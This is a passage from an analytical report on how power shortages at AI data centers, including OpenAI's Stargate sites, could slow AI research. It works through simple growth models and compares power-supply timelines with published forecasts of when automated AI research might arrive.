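This could be an early sign that power is limiting the largest sites. It could also be a gap in the data, since Epoch AI counts a project only after construction starts, and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. A 3 GW site could still be running by mid-2028, but its developer would probably have to start building within the next few months.

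OpenAI's Stargate sites have made uneven progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Abilene had 0.3 GW running and six more US sites were under construction, and it projected a total of more than 9 GW by 2029. Abilene had reached 824 MW of computing equipment by November. The other six had no computing capacity when Epoch AI last observed them between February and April. It expected the first, in Shackelford County, Texas, to start in January 2027.

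The New Mexico campus is the weakest part of the Stargate plan. Epoch AI lists it at 1,750 MW in 2028, almost a fifth of the Stargate total, but the dispute over its gas pipeline could delay its first power until 2029. Even with that delay, OpenAI could train a large model at Abilene, but it would have less capacity left for experiments and customers.

### How a shortage of deployment power reaches research

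A power shortage that falls entirely on customers could still slow research, because customers pay for the next data center. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a loop in which revenue buys computing, which leads to better models and more revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A company that had to turn customers away could find it harder to finance the sites it wanted for 2029.

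Revenue would probably fall less than computing capacity, at least at first, because a company can drop its least profitable work and raise prices for the rest. Epoch AI found in May that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so many customers would have few alternatives.

A shortage of deployment power can slow research more directly, even if a company protects its training runs, because researchers have become heavy users of deployed models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling about every month. These agents run on the same kind of capacity as customers' requests.

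A simple equation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose a company divides its computing evenly between research and customers, then loses 20% of it.

| Who bears the loss | Change in research computing | Change in the pace of software progress |
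|---|---|---|
| Customers only | None | None |
| Both equally | −20% | −10% |
| Research only | −40% | −21% |

The exponents are assumptions, and the table holds labor constant. As AI agents do more of the research, labor depends more on computing, so power matters more to progress. If agents did nearly all the research, losing 40% of the chips would cut both inputs by 40%, and progress would slow by 40% instead of 21%.

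The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

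Tadepalli objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. After accounting for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If this is right, much of the recent speedup depends on adding computing power, and a company that couldn't add any would lose that part of the speedup.

### Turning a power delay into lost time

If the largest site doubles in size every ten months, a company whose new site opens six months late has about two-thirds of the capacity on the trend. A year's delay leaves it with 44%. Once the site opens, the company can return to the old growth rate, which would keep it the same number of months behind the trend.

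A lasting cut in growth does more damage, because the gap keeps widening. The table compares the two cases with the ten-month trend.

| What happens | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-month slip | 6 months behind | 6 months behind | 6 months behind |
| One twelve-month slip | 12 months behind | 12 months behind | 12 months behind |
| Doubling every 20 months from now on | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |

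In the last row, capacity is about 43% of the trend after two years and less than a fifth after four. A late transformer or a lawsuit usually causes a slip, but slow construction of power plants and transmission lines could cause a lasting cut. The supply available after 2028 therefore matters more for AI than most of the delays reported in 2026.

Better hardware makes up for part of the loss. Computing at the largest sites has doubled every seven months while power has doubled every ten, which implies that computing per watt has grown about 43% a year. If power started doubling only every 20 months and hardware kept improving at that rate, computing would double about every 11 months. After two years, computing would be about eight months behind its own trend instead of twelve.

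Newer chips can offset a power shortage more for deployment than for training. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company short of power could therefore serve many more customers by replacing old chips, if it could get enough new ones.

Better algorithms could also offset part of the delay. Suppose that each year they triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. If that continues regardless of the power supply, the eight-month gap shrinks to about four. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth in computing, the gap stays at eight months. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much computing researchers need to find better algorithms.

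Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computing required had doubled each year. Still, Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. The study supports the smaller delay, but it covers only pretraining, and AI agents now do more of the research than they did when Barnett collected the data.

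In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with AI 2027, their scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, fully automated coding would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. They already expected slower growth in training computation and staff to push those dates back, before counting any help from AI itself.

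### Power policy and AI forecasts

By November, those forecasters thought AI's help had outweighed the slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the one with the shortest timelines had given the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029.

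METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the update, so the update shares its weaknesses. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Other people are less certain or expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many skeptics remain.

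The table lists these dates alongside the power measures described earlier, assuming companies order equipment or apply for permits around the start of 2027.

| Measure | When it could supply power |
|---|---|
| Non-firm service for a site that already has a substation and local lines | 2027 |
| Restart of the Crane reactor | Mid-2027 |
| Small gas turbines at the data center | Mid-2028 to early 2029 |
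| Gas plants that applied to PJM in April 2026 | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| Large gas turbines | 2031 or later |
| Transmission line that needs a full environmental review | Late 2030 to spring 2034 |
| New large reactor | 2033 or 2034 |

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will run on chips and power that companies have already arranged. Only the first two measures could add much before then, and most new reactors and transmission lines would come too late to affect the date. Power that arrived in 2028 could still affect the pace of research after that, because a company with automated researchers would want to run as many as it could. Each additional gigawatt might then speed up its research more than a gigawatt does today.

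Longer timelines make the slower measures more valuable. If the same milestone came in 2032, small turbines, faster queues and some new lines would have years to affect it, and by 2035 new reactors could too. Even Lifland and colleagues leave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at nearly everything will arrive in 2028 or later. Their forecast is a good reason to work first on connections that can deliver power within a year or two, but the longer projects could still help.

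Through 2028, the evidence best fits the view that power limits will delay research only briefly, because companies can favor their researchers, outbid other users and link several sites. The view that a power shortage will hold research back becomes stronger if growth in power slows for several years. By late 2027, it should be clear whether any site has passed 2 GW, as the ten-month trend implies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies allocate their computing, which would show whether customers or researchers were giving up chips.
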